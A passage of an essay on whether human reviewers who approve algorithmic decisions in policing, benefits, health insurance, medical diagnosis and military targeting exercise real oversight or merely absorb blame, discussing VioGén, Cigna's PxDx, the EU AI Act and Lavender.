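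Nobody outside the ministry can say how well the tool or the officers perform. Researchers who work on the tool with the government did much of the published evaluation. In The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022), Eticas's chief executive, Gemma Galdon, says that without independent audits the ministry can't confidently say that a death is an isolated case in a system that works.

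One death did lead to a court ruling. In September 2016 a woman in Sanlúcar la Mayor, near Seville, asked for a protection order against her husband. He had no criminal record, and officers concluded that she faced little risk. A judge refused the order, citing the VioGén score and the husband's clean record. The next month her husband stabbed her to death in the street in front of their two children. Four years later, according to The Local's *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family* (2020), Spain's National Court found that the Guardia Civil, the police force involved, had given her "inadequate" protection, and ordered the interior ministry to pay the family €180,000.

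Legal scholars describe the failure differently. Magro Servet (2021), in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración*, calls it defective control of the risk assessment, which points to the people who should have checked it rather than to the tool, as Estévez Mendoza's term "calculation error" does in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*. The ministry was responsible for both the tool and the police force, so it had to pay the family either way.

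This ruling held liable the institution that had chosen the form, the cutoffs and the staffing, so the officers were not a moral crumple zone. But compensating one family four years later doesn't give officers more time or better information in later cases. In a more recent case, a woman called Lina was rated "medium" risk, and her request for protection failed. She died three weeks later in a fire at her home, and police arrested her former partner, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

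### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Many governments have required a human check on algorithms without finding out whether people can perform it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) sorted 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world into three groups.

| What the policy calls for | Documents | Green's objection |
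|---|---|---|
| No decision made "solely" by a machine | 20 | Any token human involvement satisfies the wording, which gives agencies a reason to add a rubber stamp |
| Room for the official's discretion | 14 | People tend to override the wrong verdicts |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines it, and the usual means of achieving it don't reliably work |

Green first argues that people can't reliably do what these policies require of them. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly overrule risk scores, but typically to detain defendants whose scores favored release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining a recommendation can increase people's trust in it even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias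 but doesn't remove it.

Bainbridge's point about industrial plants also applies here. The staff have to check a tool that the agency bought to predict better than they do, and judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Green also argues that policies requiring human oversight do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a bad tool look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score that never changes a sentence serves no purpose, and that if the court didn't trust the tool to change sentences, it should have kept it out of sentencing.

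The policies also let agencies and vendors pass on the blame. Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

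Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough. The match was clearly wrong, so they deserve part of the blame. But the department's leaders had chosen to use a technology known to be inaccurate on Black faces in a city with a very large Black population, and many residents had opposed it. A tool that is nearly always wrong will eventually lead to a wrongful arrest, whoever the detective is, and the chief had more control over that risk than anyone he disciplined.

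### Institutional oversight

Green's alternative, institutional oversight, moves the scrutiny to an agency's decision whether to use an algorithm at all. Before adopting one for important decisions, the agency would have to justify it in writing, first by showing that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Green would rule out some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the tool. Whether other uses are appropriate depends on how much individual judgment the decision requires and how far tests have shown the tool to be accurate and fair.

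The agency must then produce evidence that people can oversee the tool and that they make better decisions with it than without it. Green suggests testing this first on laypeople, because such experiments are quick and cheap, then on the officials who will use the tool. After launch, the agency keeps monitoring how officials use the tool, including when they override it.

Finally, the public or an elected body must approve the agency's report before the agency can use the tool. The model for this step is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

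For VioGén, the requirement would add a test of the officers to the existing test of the score. To validate the earlier version of the form, researchers followed 3,907 women from late 2015 to April 2016 and checked how well the indicators predicted further violence. Green would also want to know whether officers can recognize the women whose risk the score underestimates, and whether it would help to make officers decide on a level before seeing the score. If officers could not recognize these women and the rule did not help, the ministry could no longer present the officers as a safeguard, and it would have to improve the tool or protect more of the women rated at low levels.

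The proposal has two weaknesses. An agency that writes its own justification can choose flattering evidence, a real danger when the people evaluating a tool also work on it. An elected council can also approve a bad tool as easily as a manager can, and the agency can then point to the vote as it used to point to the human reviewer. Green admits that public participation in such decisions is an unsolved problem. Even so, his proposal identifies who made the most important decision. If a tool fails, somebody senior will have signed a document saying that it was good enough and that the staff could catch its errors.

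### Reviewers who did catch errors

Green cites an exception to his argument. When child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse and neglect to investigate, they see a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. An evaluation found that staff overrode many erroneous scores, even though the county makes overriding harder than agreeing by asking for a written justification and a supervisor's approval.

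One likely reason is that staff could read the report itself and notice when it didn't fit the score. Supervisors also had full discretion over the decision. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues more generally that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the people around a system, not just on how one person interacts with a machine. For example, a screener is better placed to question a score when her supervisor takes her doubts seriously than when he only counts the cases she closes.

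The Allegheny result shows that people can sometimes oversee an algorithm. It is compatible with Green's claim that they can't do so reliably and that nobody should assume they can without evidence. He wants agencies to provide evaluations like this one. The result also weakens his charge that human review is a pretense, at least where an agency can show that its reviewers catch errors.

Green also replies that even perfect oversight would legitimize tools that are unjust no matter how accurate they are. That may be a good reason not to use such a tool, but it has little bearing on whether the person approving its verdicts is a crumple zone. An official who can spot and correct errors can fairly be held responsible for the ones she lets through, even if her agency should never have bought the system.

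### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The best-known law of the "solely automated" type is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). With several exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

A literal reading of Article 22 would let the benefits office in the earlier example avoid the article's restrictions by pointing to its reviewer, who spends twenty seconds on each case. European data protection authorities rejected this reading in 2018 and called for human involvement to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", in guidance that Green quotes. Some guidance goes further and treats a decision as automated if the human agrees with the machine too often.

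A 2015 Spanish law has the same weakness. It requires public bodies to supervise and audit their automated decisions, but only when no person is involved. Eticas explains that VioGén is exempt from this scrutiny because an officer confirms each score. It still argues that audits should be compulsory, because officers rarely change the result.

In 2023 the EU Court of Justice closed much of this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when deciding on loans. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the court considered whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one before it. If it did, the score can itself count as the automated decision, even though a person at the bank had both the formal and the real power to decide otherwise.

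Under this ruling, a bank employee's signature no longer protects the agency that produced the score. The more she defers to the score, the stronger the argument that the agency made the decision. In a moral crumple zone, her deference would instead shield the system from blame. Of the European rules on approvers, this one does the most to shift responsibility towards those who control the decision.

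Its main weakness is proof, because an outsider can rarely find out why an employee made a decision. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made the decision, and they note that the required level of human involvement is still unclear. A high rate of agreement with the scores is some evidence of deference, but it could also mean that the scores are good.

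The ruling also doesn't automatically apply to VioGén, because a separate EU directive with similar restrictions governs the police when they enforce criminal law. Article 22 deals with the rights of the person affected, so it doesn't settle whether the employee who deferred to the score deserves blame.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers and their employers

The EU's AI Act regulates the approver's job more directly, for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission estimated that these make up 5 to 15 percent of the systems on the EU market. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them.

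Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits and, where appropriate, to disregard, override or stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias.

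Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". These requirements are close to Sterz and colleagues' first two conditions, causal power and epistemic access. A benefits office would break the rule if it appointed an untrained reviewer with no authority to reject a score, and the reviewer could point to the breach if she were blamed. Time for review isn't on the list, though a court could reasonably count it as support.

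Article 26 makes an overseer's employer responsible for giving her the means to do the job. It doesn't assign blame when a properly trained and supported overseer misses an error, though that is when blaming her is most plausible.

Laux and Ruschemeier criticize the AI Act for giving the explicit duty on automation bias to the provider, although the deployer controls many of the causes, such as workload, training and the working environment. They think courts should read a similar duty for deployers into Article 26, which doesn't mention one. They also fear that providers will treat their duty as a matter of notification. An on-screen warning that people tend to trust machines too much would then count as compliance, and it would later serve as proof that the overseer knew the risk. Under this reading, Article 14 would help turn the overseer into a moral crumple zone. Laux and Ruschemeier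 argue against it because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

The duty is also hard to enforce. A single wrong approval isn't enough to show that an overseer was biased, and rerunning her work as an experiment would cost too much. The practical option is for experts to examine her working conditions, including the time stamps on her decisions. A court would learn a good deal about both the overseer and her employer from a log showing one approval every twenty seconds.

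Sometimes people cannot agree on what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring, in which a provider treats its tool as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 percent of the highest group's. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test, but picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer could reasonably decide that the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios. If she approved the list, it would be hard to tell whether she had deferred to the tool or used her own judgment.

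The act also has a loophole much like the one in Article 22. Providers can decide for themselves that a system isn't high-risk if it meets one of several conditions. One exemption covers systems not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". But automation bias can affect the reviewer even if the provider didn't intend the system to influence her. If the provider relies on this exemption, Article 14 and its protection for the reviewer don't apply, so her presence helps remove the requirement to check whether she can do the job.

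Complying with the AI Act doesn't guarantee compliance with the GDPR. A bank could train its staff well and warn them about automation bias, but its decisions would still count as automated under the SCHUFA test if a credit score determined the outcome in practice.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the act to refer to current research on automation bias. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for this bias might be the best method, but they doubt that legislators will want to impose the cost. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* also calls for continuous assessment of how effective human control is. Both proposals are close to Green's requirement that an agency show its human check works, but neither includes the public vote he proposes.

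### The UK committee on human rights

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarizes the committee's reasoning that the person reviewing an automated outcome should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

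Independence in this sense is hard to achieve, because a reviewer who sees the score before the file will struggle to ignore it. She could meet the standard by making a preliminary decision before seeing the score, an approach that helped in some experiments Green cites. But this takes longer and would remove much of the saving that led the office to buy the software.

Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their own view in the time available. This fills a gap in the committee's test, because a fully informed, independent reviewer could still have a manager who reverses every rejection.

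The committee also finds that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems. These organizations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot risks. The committee believes that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for both developers and deployers. The committee also wants a dedicated AI law and a new regulator. At least 13 British regulators now have some responsibility for AI, but none specializes in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

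Together, these proposals would do more than the AI Act to place responsibility on those who have control. The test for meaningful involvement would stop an organization from shifting blame to a reviewer, and the developer's duties would stop a vendor from shifting it to the organization. But the proposals are only recommendations. The government's deadline for a reply has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

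## Doctors who approve medical findings and insurance denials made by software

Private companies also have people review software's decisions because the law requires it. In many American states, a doctor has to review a claim before a health insurer can reject it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of the hundreds of thousands of claims they rejected, according to a 2023 investigation by the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

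### How Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), uses a list of the tests and procedures that the company accepts for particular illnesses. When a bill arrives for a test that doesn't match the patient's diagnosis, the software marks it for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor the insurer employs to review claims. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said that signing 50 took 10 seconds. Internal records show more than 300,000 such denials in two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 100 hours of work among all the doctors.

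PxDx made it worthwhile for Cigna to reject small claims. An ordinary medical denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to PxDx, estimated that it would reject 17,800 more claims a year as a result and save about $2.4 million, and added the test. It also predicted that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

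Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that it identifies claims Cigna has a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors. That is a fair defense if the list is right about the individual patient, but it was wrong about Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which only a test could have revealed. An outside doctor then read the file and found the test justified, seven months after it was done.

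One case can't show how often the list is wrong. Patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older and disabled Americans, appeal about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and about 80 percent of those appeals succeed. ProPublica reported these figures from a letter that a congressional committee chair sent to the company. They don't cover PxDx denials, and patients with strong cases are probably the most likely to appeal. Still, that is a high reversal rate for decisions that a doctor had supposedly considered.

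Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain. In January 2026 Cigna's chief executive told Congress that AI is "never used for a denial", according to KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want to Limit AI in Insurance*. That may be narrowly true, since matching codes against a list is hardly AI, but the doctor who signs is in the same position whether a neural network or a list produced the verdict.

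### Why patients sued Cigna and not its doctors

In July 2023, patients filed a class action in California against Cigna's companies, but not its doctors. They say their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, but that the directors had no real part in the decisions, which would make the doctors' signatures evidence against the company.

Cigna argued that it was complying with the plans because its doctors use the algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in March 2025. According to Courthouse News, he wrote that accepting it would allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", contrary to the plain language of the plan. He was deciding only whether the case could continue. At that stage a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he made no finding about how Cigna's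 doctors had actually reviewed claims.

The judge also narrowed the case. Cigna produced evidence that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, and the plaintiffs offered none to the contrary, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Those three could therefore no longer sue over the use of PxDx. The judge dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for the unpaid benefits themselves, as Cigna (2025) notes in its formal answer, which denies that the company broke federal benefits law.

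Another plaintiff withdrew in August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed in the stipulation that the plaintiffs ask by October 29 to represent everyone in their position, and that written arguments on the request continue until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut. No court appears to have decided yet whether PxDx is lawful.

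The doctors' signatures have therefore not made them the crumple zone in court. One reason is that patients have little to gain by suing them. A patient once sued a Cigna medical director for negligence over an ordinary refusal to cover throat surgery. The judge dismissed the claim because ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, overrides it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. The doctor's only connection with the patient was through the health plan. This reasoning would protect a careless reviewer as well as a careful one, so the dismissal does not show whether he deserved blame.

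Outside court, the doctors did face blame. ProPublica named three medical directors and reported how many claims each had denied. One had denied 121,000 in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the doctors' average speed.

These doctors might reply that opening every file would have put their jobs at risk, and some evidence supports this. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Debby Day, who reviewed claims at Cigna for 15 years, says her bosses cared more about speed than accuracy and that the company threatened to fire her (Rucker and Armstrong, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*). However, she reviewed cases that nurses had flagged, not PxDx batches. Newser reports that Cigna calls her a "disgruntled" former employee and says its policies don't encourage denials.

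Even if Day is right, the pressure only partly excuses the doctors who signed. They knew whether they had read the file, and on Sterz and colleagues' account, an unattractive option is still an option. But Cigna had far more control over how much review a claim received than any doctor on the scorecard. It designed the batches, and a former official told ProPublica that its legal department had approved the idea.

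### What sign-off laws require

California law already allowed only a licensed clinician to deny care as medically unnecessary, and the plaintiffs accuse Cigna of breaking that law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) adds rules for insurers that use software. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances.

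The rules cover any "algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid them by arguing that its list isn't AI. They also apply to reviews after treatment. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds probably couldn't comply.

The law is weaker on time and independence. It sets deadlines for health plans, such as five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one, but no minimum time for a review. It also doesn't stop a plan from ranking its doctors by speed. The regulator can fine the plan for violations, which puts the penalty on the party that controls the workload. But a written denial to a treating doctor must include the name and direct phone number of the professional "responsible". This makes the reviewer answerable, though a reviewer who had only seconds for the case could explain little by phone. It can also help patients. In the throat surgery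 case, the medical director reversed his decision within four days, after the surgeon gave him new information.

Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, is more specific about independence. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires a medical director to review each denial individually, "exercise independent medical judgment" and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This rules out signing denials in batches, but it too sets no minimum review time and does not protect a doctor whose boss wants faster work.

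An earlier version, the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2175* (2025), would have made it "unprofessional conduct" for a clinician to deny a claim without individual review, but the legislature dropped this clause. The clause would have given doctors a strong reason to refuse batch work and something to cite to their managers. But it would also have put their licenses at risk over a process that only the insurer could redesign, and without a matching penalty for the insurer, it would have come close to writing a moral crumple zone into law.

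In 2026, seven more states passed laws on AI in coverage decisions, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Georgia's requires a licensed provider to review and approve each denial, and Utah's requires the reviewer's independent medical judgment. Iowa's requires the reviewing organization to attest in writing to the reviewer's qualifications, according to the National Law Review. But a qualified reviewer can still sign a denial without reading the case. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he has seen requires human sign-off but doesn't specify what that means. State laws also can't regulate the self-insured plans that many employers use.

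Reporting requirements may do more. Washington's law requires insurers to report each year on denials made with the help of AI. If regulators also asked for the time spent on each case and the share of verdicts doctors changed, they could see where review was nominal. Cigna's scorecards suggest that insurers could easily supply at least some of these figures.

### Doctors working with a failing AI

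Doctors can miss a machine's errors even when they have time and access to the evidence. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues gave 48 participants both. They call the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

The participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, replaying them as often as they liked, and classified each as normal or abnormal. An AI also classified each one, and the researchers told participants that it had been 96 percent accurate in validation. But the researchers had edited its answers so that it got worse every ten recordings. In the last ten, the AI was always wrong, and as a further clue that something had broken, the picture of the heart sound came from a different recording than the audio.

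| AI reliability | The AI's errors in ten recordings | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1 false alarm | 81 percent |
| 60 percent | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Above 60 percent, but below the unaided level |
| 50 percent | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Above 50 percent, but below the unaided level |
| 0 percent | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58 percent, also below the unaided level |

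The paper's text gives exact averages only for the first and last stages. In the last stage, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the participants' 58 percent accuracy was also the rate at which they overrode it. They accepted its wrong verdict the other 42 percent of the time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

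Half the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. This safeguard, much like one that might make a benefits reviewer more independent, didn't work here. In the last stage, the group that judged first got 52 percent right, compared with 65 percent for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The first group's unaided accuracy had not fallen significantly over the experiment, so these participants were changing correct answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in their own first judgments fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

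The experiment was small and artificial. Participants had no patient to examine and no other tests to consult, and the AI deteriorated much faster than a real one probably would. The stages always came in the same order, and the last stage combined a useless AI with mismatched pictures, so nobody can tell which of these had more effect. The result justifies testing the judge-first method before relying on it, but not abandoning it everywhere.

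### When doctors do catch errors

The participants did score higher than the AI in the two middle stages, so they must have overruled some of its wrong answers.

Expertise may help doctors resist wrong suggestions from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 percent to 46.

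Experience made no clear difference in the heart-sound study, but only 11 of its participants were experienced physicians. They came from various specialties, while the radiologists were working in their own field.

The outside doctor who reversed van Terheyden's denial also had the medical record, did not work for the insurer and knew that the patient was disputing the decision. Someone checking a stream of routine verdicts has no such warning that one deserves a closer look. The two tasks are very different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it favors sending doubtful cases to an independent reviewer over asking one doctor to stay alert through thousands of ordinary ones.

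### The physician's double bind

Regulators nevertheless rely on the treating doctor. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, describes the clinician as the "final filter" and warns that people aren't always effective or consistent in this role.

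A doctor in this position can get into trouble either way. If she follows an AI that turns out to be wrong, a patient's lawyer can ask why she didn't use her own judgment. If she overrules one that turns out to be right, the lawyer can ask why she ignored it. The second question becomes harder to answer as the tools improve. In a study of 357 patients at risk of heart disease, an AI stethoscope helped primary care providers detect 92 percent of significant valve disease, compared with 46 percent using an ordinary stethoscope, HealthDay (2026) reports. A doctor who hears nothing unusual and dismisses the alert may well be sending home a patient with a damaged valve. (Detection rates leave out false alarms, which are a reason not to obey every alert.)

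The heart-sound experiment shows why no simple rule solves the doctor's problem. Always following the AI would have given participants 90 percent accuracy in the first stage, better than they managed, and zero in the last. From the second stage on, they would have done better by relying on their own ears. But most of them didn't notice that the AI had become less accurate, so they had no way of knowing when to switch, even though someone looking back at a single mistake can always name the rule that would have prevented it.

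Shefali Patil of the University of Texas at Austin and her colleagues predict that society will unrealistically expect doctors to know when to trust an AI and when to override it. Healthcare in Europe quotes Patil as saying that this is "shifting liability onto physicians", and the researchers warn that the pressure could cause burnout and more errors. Mock-juror studies of radiologists have begun to test how people assign such blame.

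Doctors have always had to weigh lab results and colleagues' opinions that might be wrong, and malpractice law generally requires them to take reasonable care, not to be right. A doctor who disagrees with the AI, writes down why and orders an ultrasound has a decent defense whatever the scan shows. But when she reads a lab result, she can usually assume that somebody else has checked the equipment. If nobody monitors the AI, she has to check it herself, which is hard to do when she sees only one patient at a time.

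Schlicker and colleagues point out that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to notice a malfunction, because they can track results across many patients. It is fair to blame a doctor for ignoring a murmur she plainly heard, but much less fair to blame her for not noticing that software advertised as 96 percent accurate had stopped working.

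## Officers who approve computer-generated targets, and meaningful human control

The doctors in the heart-sound experiment had time to check, but in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, at least one Israeli intelligence officer reportedly took about 20 seconds to approve a person as a target for bombing. Campaigners first demanded "meaningful human control" in the debate about weapons. They wanted people to have real, informed influence over what a system does, beyond a formal power to approve it.

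### What six officers said about Lavender

The 20 seconds come from *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine published in April 2024. He interviewed six intelligence officers, each identified only by an initial. They said the Lavender software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People who scored above a cutoff, which the army raised and lowered, became potential targets, even if they were low-ranking. In the early weeks, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, along with their homes.

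About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that about 90 percent belonged to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked someone. One officer said he approved dozens of targets a day at about 20 seconds each and added nothing except a stamp of approval. He checked only that the target was male, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks and a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

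That check can catch only one kind of error. Abraham's sources said Lavender also picked out police officers and civil defense workers, whose communications resembled those of militants, as well as people who shared a militant's name or had his old phone. Most of them would have been men, so they would have passed the check. If the software was wrong about 10 percent of 37,000 people, it marked some 3,700 by mistake. The army didn't attack everyone on the list, but the procedure the officers describe would not have removed the men among those 3,700.

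The 20 seconds were also one officer's habit and, as far as the article shows, not a quota. Even 60 approvals at that speed take only 20 minutes, so unlike the benefits reviewer, he could perhaps have looked into some of his cases. That makes him easier to blame than her. But the army didn't require him to do more, and officers said their superiors kept demanding more targets. The people who told him he didn't need to look are easier to blame than he is.

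### The army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute most of this. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the IDF's reply to The Guardian, and The Washington Times (2024) quotes a statement from the IDF's website.

| Point | The officers' account | The army's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that marks people as suspected militants | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources |
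| What its output means | Officers could treat it like a human decision | Not a list of confirmed operatives "eligible to attack" |
| What the human does | Confirms in about 20 seconds that the target is male | Independently examines whether the target is lawful |

The army acknowledges that Lavender exists and compiles information on militants, and Opinio Juris notes that it doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Abraham adds two pieces of evidence that don't depend on his anonymous sources. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described humans as a bottleneck in both finding and approving targets. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the unit's AI center described a tool that finds dangerous people by their likeness to known militants. That description is hard to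 reconcile with the army's statement that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

All the claims about the approval step come from anonymous testimony, including the 20 seconds, the check of the target's sex, the sample and the error rate. The Guardian reported the story at the same time, but it relied on the same six officers, so its report is not independent confirmation. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge such claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection. The officers are more believable because they described conduct that reflects badly on themselves, but six people's accounts can't show how a typical officer behaved.

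Both accounts could be partly true. The army says analysts have orders to verify each target, while the officers describe what happened during a few weeks of the war. Cigna similarly said its doctors examined claims.

More time would have helped the officers only if the information they reviewed had been reliable. Even a careful officer can approve the wrong man if the file is based on the wrong phone number. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, so using them risks breaching the duty to distinguish civilians from military targets.

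### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg had reported that Maven, the Pentagon's AI-supported targeting system, recommended the site. In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry, and the public accounts don't establish who approved the target, how long they took or what they saw.

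Further details about the information behind the target have come only at second hand, from anonymous officials. *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* ("Bloomberg learned of US errors before the strike on a school in Iran"; Shafirko, 2026), on a Russian state broadcaster's website, relays Bloomberg's report that an intelligence analyst noticed years before the war that the targeted site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. But the tool was not connected to the official database from which the military chose its targets, so the information never reached commanders. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), in a partisan newsletter, summarizes a later Bloomberg investigation that also mentions outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

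If this is right, an approver could have read the whole target file and still approved a strike on a school. Petraeus's statement may well be true, but it is little help in deciding who was at fault. The pace of the campaign didn't help either. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Washington Post reported that an Anthropic chatbot helped the military identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about 40 an hour. How much attention each target received depends on how many people were checking them, which the report doesn't mention.

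### Where the phrase came from

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group asked what that control would consist of. In a memorandum for diplomats that November, it proposed three requirements. The people planning and launching an attack should know about the target area, the weapon's likely effects and why that target was suggested. A human should have to take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack should be accountable for the result.

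The Lavender officer approved a target every 20 seconds without knowing why the software had suggested it. Under the group's proposal, his approval would not have counted as meaningful control, and holding him accountable would not have made up for the missing information.

Diplomats took up the phrase "meaningful human control" in Geneva, where talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Most states could support the phrase partly because they didn't have to agree on what "meaningful" meant. Later drafts used other words, such as "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

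### The American wording

The United States never adopted the phrase "meaningful human control". A Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The choice of "judgment" over "control" is deliberate. American officials have argued that a commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without anyone steering it or approving each target. A self-guided missile may carry out the commander's intention more accurately than one steered by hand.

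That is a reasonable argument against equating control with manual control. Taking over by hand made things worse for the pilots of Flight 447. But requiring "appropriate" judgment lets the military that uses a weapon decide how much is enough. Under "meaningful human control", an outsider can at least ask whether the person's involvement made a difference.

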